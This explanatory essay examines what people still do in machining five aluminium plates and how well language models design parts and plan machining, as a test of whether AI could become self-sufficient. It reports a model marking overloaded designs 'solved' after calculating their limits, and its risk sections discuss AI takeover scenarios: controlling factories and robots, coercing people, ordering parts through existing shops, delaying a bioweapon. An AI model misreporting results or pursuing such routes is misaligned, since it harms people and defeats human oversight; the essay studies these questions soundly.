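# From digital design to finished part: what automated manufacturing still requires of people

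## How a metal part gets made, and why it matters for AI risk

Machining is the shaping of a part by cutting material away from a solid piece of metal or plastic, called the stock. Most metal parts that have to fit something else accurately are machined at some point, including shafts, bearing housings, valve bodies and engine pistons. Computers have steered the cutting for decades. A CNC (computer numerical control) machine moves its cutter along a path set by a program, and engineers now use software to design the part and generate most of that program. Large language models have begun to attempt some of the planning in between. A machine shop is therefore a good place to ask what would still prevent an AI system from making a physical object if it could do all the thinking.

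Making metal parts still takes a lot of people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* (2026) counts about 288,300 machinists in the United States in 2025. *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Programmers*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, gives 28,300 people in 2024 whose main job is to write the programs that control the machine tools. Many machinists also write programs, so the ratio of ten to one is only a rough guide to how the work is divided.

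### Why risk researchers ask

Much of the writing on how an AI might take power from humans involves factories, robots or power stations at some stage. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that many routes to AI takeover go through control of new physical infrastructure, so faster growth of automated industry would, other things equal, make the danger arrive sooner.

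Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion from a sceptical starting point. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people afterwards. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Controlling physical systems and surviving without people both require machinery as well as intelligence.

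In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, based a forecasting milestone on the same dependence. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population: a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that killed everybody before reaching that point would also lose the people who keep its power on. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the AI waits to release its bioweapon until the United States has built it enough robots.

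If this is right, the time between AI that can out-think people and AI that can do without them is a period of warning. Forethought expects such an interval because physical tasks are more varied than cognitive ones, leave fewer records to train on and run into more real-world friction. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty and puts his median at fifty. They disagree partly about how much work robots will leave to people. Lee accepts that robots may come to do 99% of the work in many jobs, but he expects the other 1% to need people on site all over the world, for example at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that remaining work. It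 is hard to judge between them without looking at which tasks still need people in an actual trade.

There is a serious objection to treating the interval as safe. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that an AI could use the computers, industrial machines and DNA synthesis laboratories that humans have already built to build its own successors to them. In one RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. An AI with access to money and email would hardly need its own machine shop, because it could order parts from existing ones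 like any other customer.

Slow physical automation mainly delays the outcomes in which an AI has no further use for people. It protects much less against an AI that gets people to work for it, and the fewer people the AI needs, the weaker the protection. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She worries more as that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough.

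### Five aluminium plates

Suppose a company that builds machines orders five identical plates. Each starts as a block of 6061, a common aluminium alloy, that is 300 mm long, 80 mm wide and 40 mm thick and weighs about 2.6 kg. The finished plate has two holes, or bores, 25 mm in diameter through its thickness, with their centres 250 mm apart. It also has pockets (flat-bottomed recesses) and tapped holes (holes with a screw thread) on two sides. It is an ordinary part that might carry a pair of shafts or locating pins.

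The difficulty is in the tolerances, the permitted deviations from the stated dimensions. The bores have tolerance class H7 in the international system of fits. The H means that the smallest permitted diameter is the nominal size, and the 7 sets the width of the permitted range, which is 21 micrometres for a 25 mm hole. Any diameter from 25.000 to 25.021 mm is acceptable, so a pin slightly under 25 mm will always fit with little play. The distance between the bores must be within 0.025 mm of 250 mm, or one part in ten thousand. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, machinists sometimes work to a ten-thousandth of an inch, about 2.5 micrometres, so by that standard the plate requires care but is ordinary work.

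A shop would make the plate on a milling machine, where a spinning cutter removes metal from clamped work. On a three-axis machine, the cutter and the work move relative to each other in straight lines left and right, forward and back, and up and down. The cutter always points the same way, so it can reach only what is open from that direction. Each clamping of the part in one orientation, together with the preparation it requires, is called a setup. The plate has features on two sides, so it needs at least two setups, which makes ten clampings for the batch. In turning, the other basic process, the work spins in a lathe while a tool that does not rotate moves along it and towards its centre. Turning makes round shapes, such as the pins that would go into the bores. Many parts need both milling and turning.

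Batch size matters as much as shape. If preparation takes *P* hours, cutting takes *c* hours per part and the batch has *n* parts, each part takes *P/n + c* hours. Suppose, for illustration, that preparation takes eight hours and cutting takes half an hour. In a batch of five plates, each plate takes 2.1 hours, and three quarters of that is preparation. In a batch of ten thousand, preparation falls to about three seconds per plate. A mass producer can therefore spend months on special clamps and automatic loaders for a single part design, because the labor of the people who do that work adds little to the time per part. In high-mix production, which makes many different parts in small batches, preparation starts again with every order. The Bureau describes precision machinists as often making small batches or single items. New machines, prototypes and repairs all require this kind of work,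 so an AI trying to build up unfamiliar equipment would need a lot of it.

### One order, from request to parcel

The order begins when the machine builder needs two shafts held a fixed distance apart. One of its design engineers models the part's shape in CAD (computer-aided design) software. Engineers usually exchange such models as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes a solid by its exact faces and edges. The model shows every bore at exactly 25 mm, which no shop can deliver, so the engineer adds a drawing with the tolerances, threads and datums. A datum is a surface, axis or point from which the machinist and the inspector locate the other features. Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, writes in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* (2026) that almost every precision-machined part in production has a drawing or a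 digital equivalent. The machine builder sends the model and drawing to the shop with a quantity and a date. The shop's estimator, who in a small shop is often the owner, sends back a price, and the machine builder accepts it.

Someone then has to make a process plan, which lists the operations, their order, the tools, and how the machinist will hold the part for each operation. For the plates, one decision is whether to cut both bores in the same setup. If the machinist unclamps the block between bores, any error in putting it back changes the 250 mm spacing between them. O*NET OnLine lists this planning as a task for CNC programmers, along with grouping the shop's orders to reduce total setup time.

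The programmer takes the plan and the model into CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software, chooses speeds and feed rates, and has the software compute the toolpath, the line along which the cutter moves. The results are a program in G-code, the instruction language that most CNC machines read, and an instruction sheet for whoever prepares the machine. The programmer tests the program in simulation or by watching a trial run. O*NET's task list still mentions punched tape, so it probably lags behind practice a little. Even this job is less of a desk job than it sounds. In O*NET's survey, 88% of programmers wore protective equipment every day, and 60% used their hands continually or almost continually to handle objects, tools or controls. Some of those controls may be keyboards, but the protective equipment suggests that programmers also work near the machines.

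The shop has handled only information so far, but now it needs metal. A buyer orders 6061 bar from a supplier, who saws it into slightly oversize blocks, and a machinist or storekeeper collects the cutters and fits them into their holders. This step starts with a list of material and tools and ends with five blocks and a row of assembled tools next to the machine.

Setup gets the machine ready to run the program. The machinist bolts down the workholding (the vices, chucks, clamps and fixtures that hold a part), cleans it and seats the block firmly in it. The machinist then measures the block's position, so that the program's zero point matches the right place on the metal, and measures each tool. O*NET OnLine's *Multiple Machine Tool Setters, Operators, and Tenders, Metal and Plastic* describes workers positioning, adjusting and securing stock against stops or in chucks and fixtures.

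Cutting is the most automated step, and the machine does nearly all the physical work. It follows the program to cut the block into a plate, which comes out with sharp edges. An operator watches for broken tools and for chatter, a self-sustaining vibration between cutter and part that spoils the surface, and turns the plate over for the second setup. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that one operator can often control several machines at once.

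Cutting leaves burrs, thin ragged ridges along the edges that can slice a finger or keep the plate from sitting flat. Someone removes them, usually by hand with a file or scraper if the batch is small. The 2012 edition of *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* lists deburring all surfaces among a machinist's typical duties.

The clean plate is then inspected against the drawing and accepted or rejected, often with a record of the measurements. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, quality control inspectors use calipers, gauges and micrometers, but more commonly use electronic equipment. To check the spacing of the bores, a shop would probably use a coordinate measuring machine (CMM), which touches or scans a part to measure its geometry. In many shops the machinist does the first check at the machine, and the next four plates wait for the result. Finally, somebody packs the accepted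 plates, labels the box and hands it to a carrier.

Who does which of these jobs depends on the shop. The Bureau describes machinists programming their own machines in one passage and separate CNC programmers writing the programs in another, and each description is true of some shops. In a small shop, one person may do everything from planning the work to shipping the finished part.

An AI that did all the thinking would take over the design, the quote, the plan and the program, and many of the judgements made later at the machine and the inspection bench. But the thinking can't be cleanly separated from the physical handling. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket engine parts, argues in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025) that a written plan is one of the easiest parts of the job, and that much of what machinists know about tools,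 materials and forces never gets written down because teaching it in person is quicker. Andy is more optimistic about the planning but expects many unforeseen problems in integrating a model that plans perfectly with a mostly automated shop.

In her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra tests how far a sector has automated by imagining how much output would fall if all the people were removed. She holds that the fall is, and always has been, 100% in every major sector, and she calls the first point at which it is smaller "adequacy". The answer depends on how long one waits. In the shop with the five plates, the machine would finish its current program and then stop with a plate in the vice. A shop with automatic loaders might carry on for hours or days. The test also doesn't measure how much the machines contribute. Output would collapse without CNC machines too, because people and machines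 are complements here, and even a very productive machine can be useless without people.

### Machining as a test case

The main reason to choose machining is that it makes the parts of other machines. Machinists produce replacements for broken components in industrial equipment, and tool and die makers, a closely related trade, make the dies and moulds that other factories use to form metal and plastic. When Forethought discusses robots that build robots, it describes a set of factories in which machines make parts for machines that make further parts, rather than a single robot copying itself. Machine tools would almost certainly be part of that loop.

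Machining is also a relatively favourable case for AI. Its instructions are already digital, and as Karvonen points out, CAM software can simulate most of its operations accurately, whereas many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. If people are hard to remove from a machine shop, that is some evidence that they will be hard to remove from less digital trades such as construction or repair. This inference does not apply to every factory. A plant that makes one product in huge volume may already need far fewer workers per item, and Lee suspects that machines already do most routine tasks in chip factories, while people fix what breaks.

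Chips are the largest omission. A self-sufficient AI population on present hardware would need purified silicon, lithography machines and a lot of electricity. A shop that can mill aluminium supplies only some of the components for the equipment involved. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Machining also depends on smelters and foundries for metal and castings, chemical plants for coolants, and electronics makers for controllers.

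A dangerous AI system could rely on biology or chemistry instead of machined parts. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI systems would direct laboratory work towards small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and never need a large robot workforce. The extinction routes that Vermeer's team could not rule out were engineered pathogens and the industrial production of extremely potent greenhouse gases. These depend on laboratories and chemical plants, so the difficulty of machining an aluminium block to within a few hundredths of a millimetre has little bearing on them.

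## Producing the design

The shop can't start making the five plates until somebody has modelled one. A language model can now do much of that work, because CAD software can build a solid from a short program and language models are good at writing programs. Deciding what the plate should be is a separate job, and most tests of AI design leave it out because the test-setter supplies the dimensions.

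### From a description to a solid

An engineer usually builds a CAD model by sketching an outline on a flat plane, extruding it into a solid, and then adding or cutting further features. Each of these actions has an equivalent in code. In CadQuery, a free library for the programming language Python, the block and its two bores take a few lines:

```python
import cadquery as cq

plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
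    .box(300, 80, 40)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .pushPoints([(-125, 0), (125, 0)])
    .hole(25)
)
```

The program makes a block of 300 by 80 by 40 mm, selects its top face, marks a point 125 mm to each side of the centre and cuts a 25 mm hole through the block at each point. CadQuery passes these instructions to a geometry kernel, the software that computes solids. The kernel works out the faces and edges and returns a B-rep, or an error if the instructions are impossible. Engineers call a model like this parametric because its dimensions remain editable. For example, changing 125 to 130 and running the program again moves both holes.

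Some systems produce a sequence of specialised sketch and extrude commands instead. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models mostly do much better with Python. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, failed to produce a valid solid for 13% of simple parts with Python and 67% with commands. In *PR-CAD*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model for CAD and got their best new parts from a specialised modelling language. Both results could be right, because a general model has presumably seen far more Python than CAD commands, and fine-tuning can compensate for that.

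The first attempt often fails, so most systems run in a loop. Ordinary software executes the program, collects any error messages, renders pictures of the solid and sends both back to the model for another try. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) describes one such system, IterCAD, in which a model with only four billion parameters had a lower error rate than GPT-5.

### How well the models do

Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 600 parts at four levels. Level 1 contains simple solids, and level 2 combines them with standard features such as rounded edges. Level 3 adds harder operations, such as sweeping an outline along a curve or blending one outline into another. Level 4 contains 100 objects from practical settings, including medical devices and consumer products. Each part has two descriptions, one of its appearance and one of the steps to build it. The models could retry up to three times after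 an error.

For the first three levels, the benchmark records how often a model fails to produce a valid solid and how well the valid ones match the reference. One measure of the match is intersection over union, the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.2 did best on level 1 from descriptions of appearance, failing on 11% of parts and averaging 0.59 on the rest. On level 3, six of the seven general-purpose models failed on between 68% and 92% of parts. Gemini 3 Flash failed on only 13%, but its score averaged 0.20. Text2CAD, a model trained specifically for this job, failed on only 2%, but its solids barely overlapped the reference shapes, averaging 0.04.

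de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, kept to easier parts: 97 plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. In their system, LLMForge, the language model fills in a structured form with the part type, dimensions and hole positions, and conventional software turns the form into a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. The model then gets criticism and up to three chances to revise. The best four of seven models scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1, with a usable mesh for 99% of the problems. This makes the task look nearly solved, but the hole count, dimensions and edge treatments contribute only a fifth of the score, while visual checks contribute two fifths. Weaker models left out features or entered impossible values, such as dimensions of zero.

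The best models usually peaked after one revision when they received only numerical scores, and after two or three when a second model wrote comments on rendered images. The revision prompt also included an instruction to round the edges by 5 to 10% of the part's shorter dimension if the design had no rounding. On an 80 mm wide plate, that could add 4 to 8 mm of unrequested rounding.

Newer models do considerably better, especially at reading engineering drawings. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of a model and an agent, the software that lets the model run tools and check its own work. The 100 tasks required editable CAD models in FreeCAD, an open-source program. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in the agent Claude Code had the highest overall score, 61%. It scored 85% on the 40 tasks that started from a drawing, compared with 63% for Opus 5 in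 the same agent. The 30 tasks that involved creating a part from text and then producing a modified version remained difficult. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on these, 44%, and all 13 systems scored zero on five of the tasks.

An 85% score combines resemblance to a reference solid with the number of correct dimensions, so it does not mean that 85% of the drawings came out right. Only six of the 40 drawings got a perfect result from any system. The grading is also strict. One task, a plate with triangular openings, had 86 named dimensions, and ten wrong or unmeasurable ones were enough for a zero. Opus 5.5 missed 12 and scored zero, while Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right. A correct shape can also lose points if its surface is divided into faces differently from the reference. The benchmark's developers work for gNucleus AI, a company with an interest in AI-generated CAD, so an independent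 replication would be useful.

Modelling is already cheap. GPT-6 Astra's run of 100 tasks cost $318, or about $3 per task, and each task took 14 minutes on average. A low success rate therefore matters little if someone can quickly recognise a bad model and try again.

The drawing results need careful interpretation, though, because the engineer who made the drawing had already chosen every dimension, and the model's task was to reconstruct a finished design. Reconstruction is useful for copying old parts, and planning the machining from a drawing, which Andy tested, also depends on it.

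Assemblies, in which several parts have to fit together, are harder to design than single parts. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 designs, many of them furniture and other objects in timber or plastic. Each specification described the object's use and manufacturing method, and listed its components, how they connect and how much clearance they need. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran for 99% of the designs, but only 58% passed every check, compared with 35% for GPT-5.5. In the joints that the software could measure, Astra's clearances were off by 0.33 mm on average, even though the specification included the correct values. Nobody built any of the designs, and a vision model judged from drawings whether they would work.

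### What a shape score misses

Overlap is a poor measure for a precise part. Leaving aside the pockets and threads, if a model produced the plate without its two bores, the solid block would be useless but would still score 0.96, because the bores occupy only about 4% of its volume. If the bores were present but 251 mm apart, the score would be about 0.998, although the spacing error would be forty times what the drawing allows.

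Resolution is another problem. Wang and colleagues divide each shape into a grid of 256 cells per side, which makes each cell about 1.2 mm wide on a 300 mm plate, while the bore diameter must fall within a range of 0.021 mm. For their second accuracy measure, Chamfer distance, they sample 30,000 points on each surface and average the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other. They first rescale every part to the same overall size, so a plate at half scale could score as well as one at full size. An and colleagues used Chamfer distance as the main reward when training their model, so correcting a small hole in a large part adds little to the reward.

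Chen and colleagues check named dimensions directly, which is much better, but their default tolerance is 1%. For the plate, this would accept a bore from 24.75 to 25.25 mm and a spacing from 247.5 to 252.5 mm. The coarse tolerance is less serious than it sounds, because a model that copies "25" into its program gets exactly 25, and its mistakes usually come from picking the wrong number or measuring from the wrong edge. A machinist would worry more that the program leaves out the part's tolerances.

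Shape scores also don't measure whether a CAD model changes correctly when someone edits it. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) ran 2,400 programs from eight AI models, most of them now superseded. Of the 1,030 programs that produced a usable solid, 58% broke at least one stated engineering or manufacturing requirement. One program wrongly tied a part's bolt holes and the base of its cone to the flange radius. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was three times that in the reference part.

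It is less clear how well models edit existing designs. Singh and colleagues found editing much easier than starting from nothing. A *BenchCAD* (2026) developer reports the opposite, that models are weakest at editing, and considers this serious because most CAD work consists of changing existing parts. The difficulty probably depends on the edit. Singh and colleagues supplied working CAD and asked for one change at a time, and even then complex edits often failed.

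### A 25 mm shaft in a 25 mm bore

The shape leaves much unspecified, including the fit between the plate and its shafts. Suppose the shafts are also nominally 25 mm. The engineer writes the fit as a pair of codes, with the bore first and the shaft second.

| Fit | Bore diameter (mm) | Shaft diameter (mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H7/g6 | 25.000 to 25.021 | 24.980 to 24.993 | 7 to 41 micrometres of clearance |
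| H7/p6 | 25.000 to 25.021 | 25.022 to 25.035 | 1 to 35 micrometres of interference |

With an H7/g6 fit, the shaft is always smaller than the bore, so it can slide or turn, while with H7/p6 it is always larger, so somebody has to force it in with a press or heat the plate first. The nominal CAD model shows a 25 mm cylinder in a 25 mm hole in both cases. GPT-6 Astra's average clearance error in Dong and colleagues' test was eight times the largest clearance in the table. An error of that size would be too large for either of these fits, though it may be tolerable in a wooden chair.

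Looking up the numbers is easy, and a language model can do it as well as an engineer, but choosing the fit requires knowing what the part is for. A shaft that must turn or come out for maintenance needs clearance. A pin that must stay put needs enough interference to remain tight at the machine's operating temperature. Aluminium expands about twice as much as steel, a difference of roughly 0.3 micrometres per degree Celsius over 25 mm. A 25 mm steel pin in an aluminium hole with only 1 micrometre of interference would therefore come loose after the joint had warmed by about four degrees, while one with 35 micrometres would stay tight for more than a hundred. H7/p6 allows both, so it may be the wrong choice for a machine that runs hot, even if every part passes inspection.

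The spacing tolerance needs the same kind of thought. Suppose the builder presses two shafts into one plate and slides a second plate over their free ends, which have been ground to g6. Each plate's spacing may be up to 25 micrometres from the nominal 250 mm, so the two spacings can differ by 50 micrometres. The clearances can absorb a difference of at most 41 micrometres, and only 7 in the worst case. Two plates that are each within tolerance might therefore not fit together. An engineer might tighten the spacing tolerance, which would raise the cost, or turn one hole in the second plate into a slot. Software can do this arithmetic for a whole assembly, but only after somebody has specified how the parts fit together and which must be interchangeable.

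None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a suitable fit from a description of the machine. De Curtò and colleagues leave tolerances and materials to future work. Current models may well be good at choosing fits, despite this lack of evidence.

### Loads, materials and shapes a shop can make

For decades, software has helped engineers check whether a part is strong enough. Finite element analysis divides the part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one stretches or bends under a given load. The result shows where the part is likely to yield and how far it will deflect. Engineers can swap one alloy for another and run the analysis again. Language models can increasingly set up such calculations. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that larger and newer language models have kept getting better at building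 mechanical models from text.

A language model can correctly calculate the load a part can bear and still fail to reject a design that exceeds it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models on problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them loaded beyond the point at which they would collapse or burst. When asked separately for the limit, Claude Opus 5 calculated it accurately every time. When asked for a full analysis, it rejected only one of the 20 overloaded beams. In some replies, it stated that the load exceeded the collapse load but still labelled the problem "solved". Any program that relied on that label would have passed the design on.

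The fault seems fixable. In a follow-up with new designs, Opus 5 rejected every impossible case when asked only whether the part could take the load or speed. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible case even in the full analysis. A careful design system would probably ask about feasibility separately anyway, since doing so takes almost no extra work.

Topology optimisation goes further and proposes the shape. The engineer specifies the available space, the loads, the supports and usually a target weight, and the software repeatedly simulates the part and removes material that contributes little. The results are often branching, bone-like forms that a three-axis milling machine cannot cut, so the engineer has to add limits on shape. The software also optimises only for the loads it is given. If the engineer doesn't specify that a maintenance crew will lift the whole machine by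 the part, the software may remove the metal needed to carry that weight.

Manufacturability checks apply rules to the finished shape. Singh and colleagues require walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm across, and a hole depth of no more than eight times the diameter. The plate's bores pass easily, with a depth of 1.6 diameters. Another common rule prohibits perfectly square inside corners in pockets, which are easy to draw but cannot be milled in the ordinary way because a spinning cutter leaves a rounded corner. Singh and colleagues call their rules general screens and do not claim that they certify a part for manufacture. Whether a particular shop can make the plate also depends on its cutters and how it can hold the block.

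The engineer supplies most of the remaining information, such as how large the loads really are, how often they repeat, what happens if the part breaks and whether the plate must match older machines. An engineer who is unsure what a surface does can protect the design by tightening every tolerance, but this raises the cost because the shop spends hours on accuracy that nobody needs. Much of the information needed for these decisions is in the customer's head or comes from watching earlier machines fail. An AI designing a part for someone else would have to ask for it.

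An AI designing its own equipment would be in a better position, because it would know what every part was for and could keep the fits, loads and materials consistent across the machine. It would still lack measurements of how a new machine behaves in use. Real loads often differ from simulated ones, and measuring the difference usually requires building and running the machine.

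## Planning the machining and writing the cutting program

The model and drawing of the plate describe its finished shape but not how to cut it, so the shop still needs a process plan and a program. The language models of early 2025 were very poor at producing these. Some newer systems do much better, mostly by leaving the geometry to conventional software, but their developers have so far cut the parts only in simulation.

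### A slender brass part

In April 2025, Karvonen asked the leading AI models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a three-axis mill and a lathe. The part was about 4.8 mm in diameter and more than ten times as long as it was wide, with fine threads, two flats milled into its round sides and several small holes across it. He considered it routine work for most machinists in a prototype shop and much simpler than the average part he used to make.

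Most of the models failed before the planning because they couldn't describe the part. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-Pro missed the flats and holes, or added holes that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro found most of the major features in about one attempt in four, so Karvonen thought only its plans were worth examining.

Those plans contained mistakes that a machinist would spot immediately. Gemini usually proposed gripping one end of the part in a collet block, a fixture that holds round parts, and milling the features at the exposed end. It then proposed turning the whole block 90 degrees to drill a hole near the other end, which would still be inside the block. In some plans, it also referenced the second setup from the raw end of the bar instead of from a surface the machine had already cut. On the plate, a mistake like that would shift everything on the second side relative to the first.

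Gemini's plan also didn't account for chatter, although a part this slender bends and vibrates easily. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the part. He thought this would probably make the thin brass bow. He would instead start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part right next to the tool. Karvonen learned this technique from other machinists; textbooks usually recommend several light passes.

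This test used one part and one judge, and all of those models are now obsolete. Karvonen has kept trying newer models and reports that they recognise more of the features but have hardly improved at spatial or mechanical reasoning, and that even Claude Fable 5, from 2026, did no better. A preview of DeepSeek V4 identified details that other models missed, but it proposed standing the part on end to drill a hole that has to go through its side.

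### Can a model learn what machinists don't write down?

Karvonen's main explanation is a lack of data. Models can learn a lot from the code, revision histories and contracts that programmers and lawyers produce, but machinists leave behind little except metal parts.

Karvonen also doubts that the methods that made models good at coding will carry over to machining. Those methods rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Code passes or fails its tests within seconds, while a machining defect may only show up years later as a slightly higher failure rate. Practice on real machines is also slow and expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage as a beginner, and he says a single mistake can easily cost hundreds of thousands.

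One suggested remedy is to pay machinists to wear cameras. Karvonen is sceptical because a fingertip can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch, about 25 micrometres, which would be invisible on video. Andy suspects that machine shops' hard drives already hold a huge training set of drawings paired with the G-code that cut the parts. This seems plausible, but many of the drawings presumably belong to customers, and a G-code file doesn't record why the programmer chose a tool or how the machinist clamped the part.

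Simulation is probably the best answer for machining in particular, since the software already exists. Karvonen worries that a model trained this way would resemble the engineers machinists complain about, who know the formulas and the CAD software but not what a shop can do.

Missing data is likely to hold up some parts of planning for much longer than others, because some mistakes are easier to simulate than others. A simulator that included the collet block would catch Gemini's error at once, since the drill would hit the block. Predicting chatter, however, requires a good model of how the part, tool and machine bend and vibrate, which varies from one machine to another.

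### Marking a plan line by line

Andy's test used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and a stricter marking scheme. Each model received an engineering drawing of a part to make on a lathe and had to return a list of operations in a fixed format. Software applied 30 to 50 pass/fail checks, such as whether roughing cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameters were within tolerance.

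The models usually got the order of operations right and fairly consistently aimed for the middle of the tolerance range. As a trap, Andy had included a bar that was big enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for holding the bar and cutting off the part. Every model rejected it every time.

The models were weaker when one operation had to allow for a later one. Before cutting a finished part off the bar, a machinist turns the outside at least 2 mm past the end of the part to leave room for a clean cut. Most models omitted this extra length more often than not, with Gemini as the exception. In some plans, the model confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, or left out a tailstock even though it had shown elsewhere that it could use one correctly.

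Andy argues that a plan generally needs a score of 100%, because a mistake usually spoils the operations that follow it. High average scores can therefore be misleading. If a model had an independent 98% chance of passing each of a plan's 40 checks, it would pass all of them only 45% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, since forgetting one support can make a plan fail several checks. Andy expects scores to jump once models apply certain skills consistently.

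The models sometimes managed the simpler of Andy's two parts, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder one. Having them review their own answers did not help, even when he added 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. Such a review gives a model no new information about the part, whereas a simulated cut would show where metal is missing or left over.

This was a weekend project with two parts, and Opus 4.6 has since had several successors, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do. Still, it suggests that by early 2026 the problem was more inconsistent use of textbook knowledge than a lack of it.

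### From a plan to G-code

A good plan still has to become a program. For the plate, a programmer would typically start by milling a flat datum face, then rough out the pockets, finish them and make the holes. Drilling is not accurate enough for an H7 bore, so the machine drills the hole slightly too small and then enlarges it with a boring bar, which has a single cutting edge. If the program's zero point is at one corner of the block's top face, boring the two holes takes only a few lines of G-code:

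```
G21 G90 G54       (millimetres, absolute positions, part zero)
T5 M6             (load the boring bar)
S1500 M3          (start the spindle at 1,500 rpm)
G0 X25 Y40        (move above the first bore)
G43 H5 Z5         (apply the tool's length and approach)
G85 Z-41 R2 F75   (feed down through the block and back out)
X275              (repeat at the second bore)
G80               (end the boring cycle)
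```

The 250 mm spacing is the difference between 275 and 25. The program does not include the 25 mm diameter, because a machinist usually sets it by adjusting the boring head, taking a cut and measuring the hole. The part's zero position and the tool's length also come from the setup, so even a flawless program depends on measurements that a person or instrument has to take in the shop.

CAM software has generated code like this for decades, along with the much longer toolpaths for pockets and curved surfaces. It also does the arithmetic for speeds. The spindle speed in revolutions per minute is

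*n* = 1000 *v* / (π*D*),

where *v* is the cutting speed in metres per minute and *D* is the cutter's diameter in millimetres. At 300 metres per minute, a 12 mm cutter should turn at about 8,000 rpm. If it has three cutting edges and each removes a slice 0.08 mm thick, the cutter should advance at about 1,900 mm per minute. The formula is easy, but good values for the cutting speed and slice thickness depend on the material, the tool and the machine. According to *Physics-Grounded Agents for Trustworthy Manufacturing* (2026), manufacturers normally tune such settings through planned experiments, empirical rules and experience on the shop floor.

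Commercial packages also automate some of the planning. They can recognise common features, pick cutters from a supplier's catalogue, apply stored settings and check a simulated cut for collisions. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025) write in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* that rule-based software of this kind can make planning two to ten times faster, but they cite no measurement. They also describe a case study in which a system found and reused earlier plans for similar parts, which cut the time to plan the operations for one shaft from between 50 and 80 minutes to about 15. One shaft is very little evidence, and independent measurements of what commercial CAM automation saves appear to be scarce.

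Faster programming can save only a limited amount of time on a small batch. If programming takes three of the eight hours of preparation for the five plates, making it ten times faster would reduce the total time per plate from 2.1 hours to about 1.6, and making it instantaneous would reduce it only to 1.5. Most of the remaining preparation is physical work.

Hoang and colleagues argue that rule-based planning is also brittle. Its rules fail on unfamiliar shapes, and a person has to intervene when a shop lacks the expected tool. Language models are attractive because they can handle situations that no rule covers.

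### Letting language models plan or write the code

Language models can give wrong numbers. Hoang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommends an 8 mm drill for a quarter-inch thread. The screw is 6.35 mm across, so it would fall through the hole. Their system, ARKNESS, extracts facts from handbooks, datasheets and annotated programs, and gives the model the relevant ones with each question. With ARKNESS, a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters matched the accuracy of GPT-4o on 155 questions about topics such as tool sizes and cutting speeds. GPT-4o is old, and a current model might well get the drill right unaided, but it still makes sense to look up a number that can ruin a part.

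Planning how to machine a part takes much more than answering questions. Design-to-Plan, a 2026 system by Muhammad Tayyab Khan and colleagues, uses several language-model agents to plan the machining from a CAD model and its drawing. *MillBill* (2026), a paper by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University and elsewhere, points out that Design-to-Plan and ARKNESS stop before generating toolpaths, so nobody tests whether their plans would produce the right shape.

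Other researchers have the model write the G-code itself. One such system, GLLM, uses a small code model fine-tuned on machining examples and compares the resulting path with a safe one by the Hausdorff distance. This is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A path can resemble a safe one and still hit a clamp. Yeonseok Lee's *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding a formal proof that the program is safe and sending any collisions back to the model for correction. The proof can only cover obstacles that somebody has described to the software.

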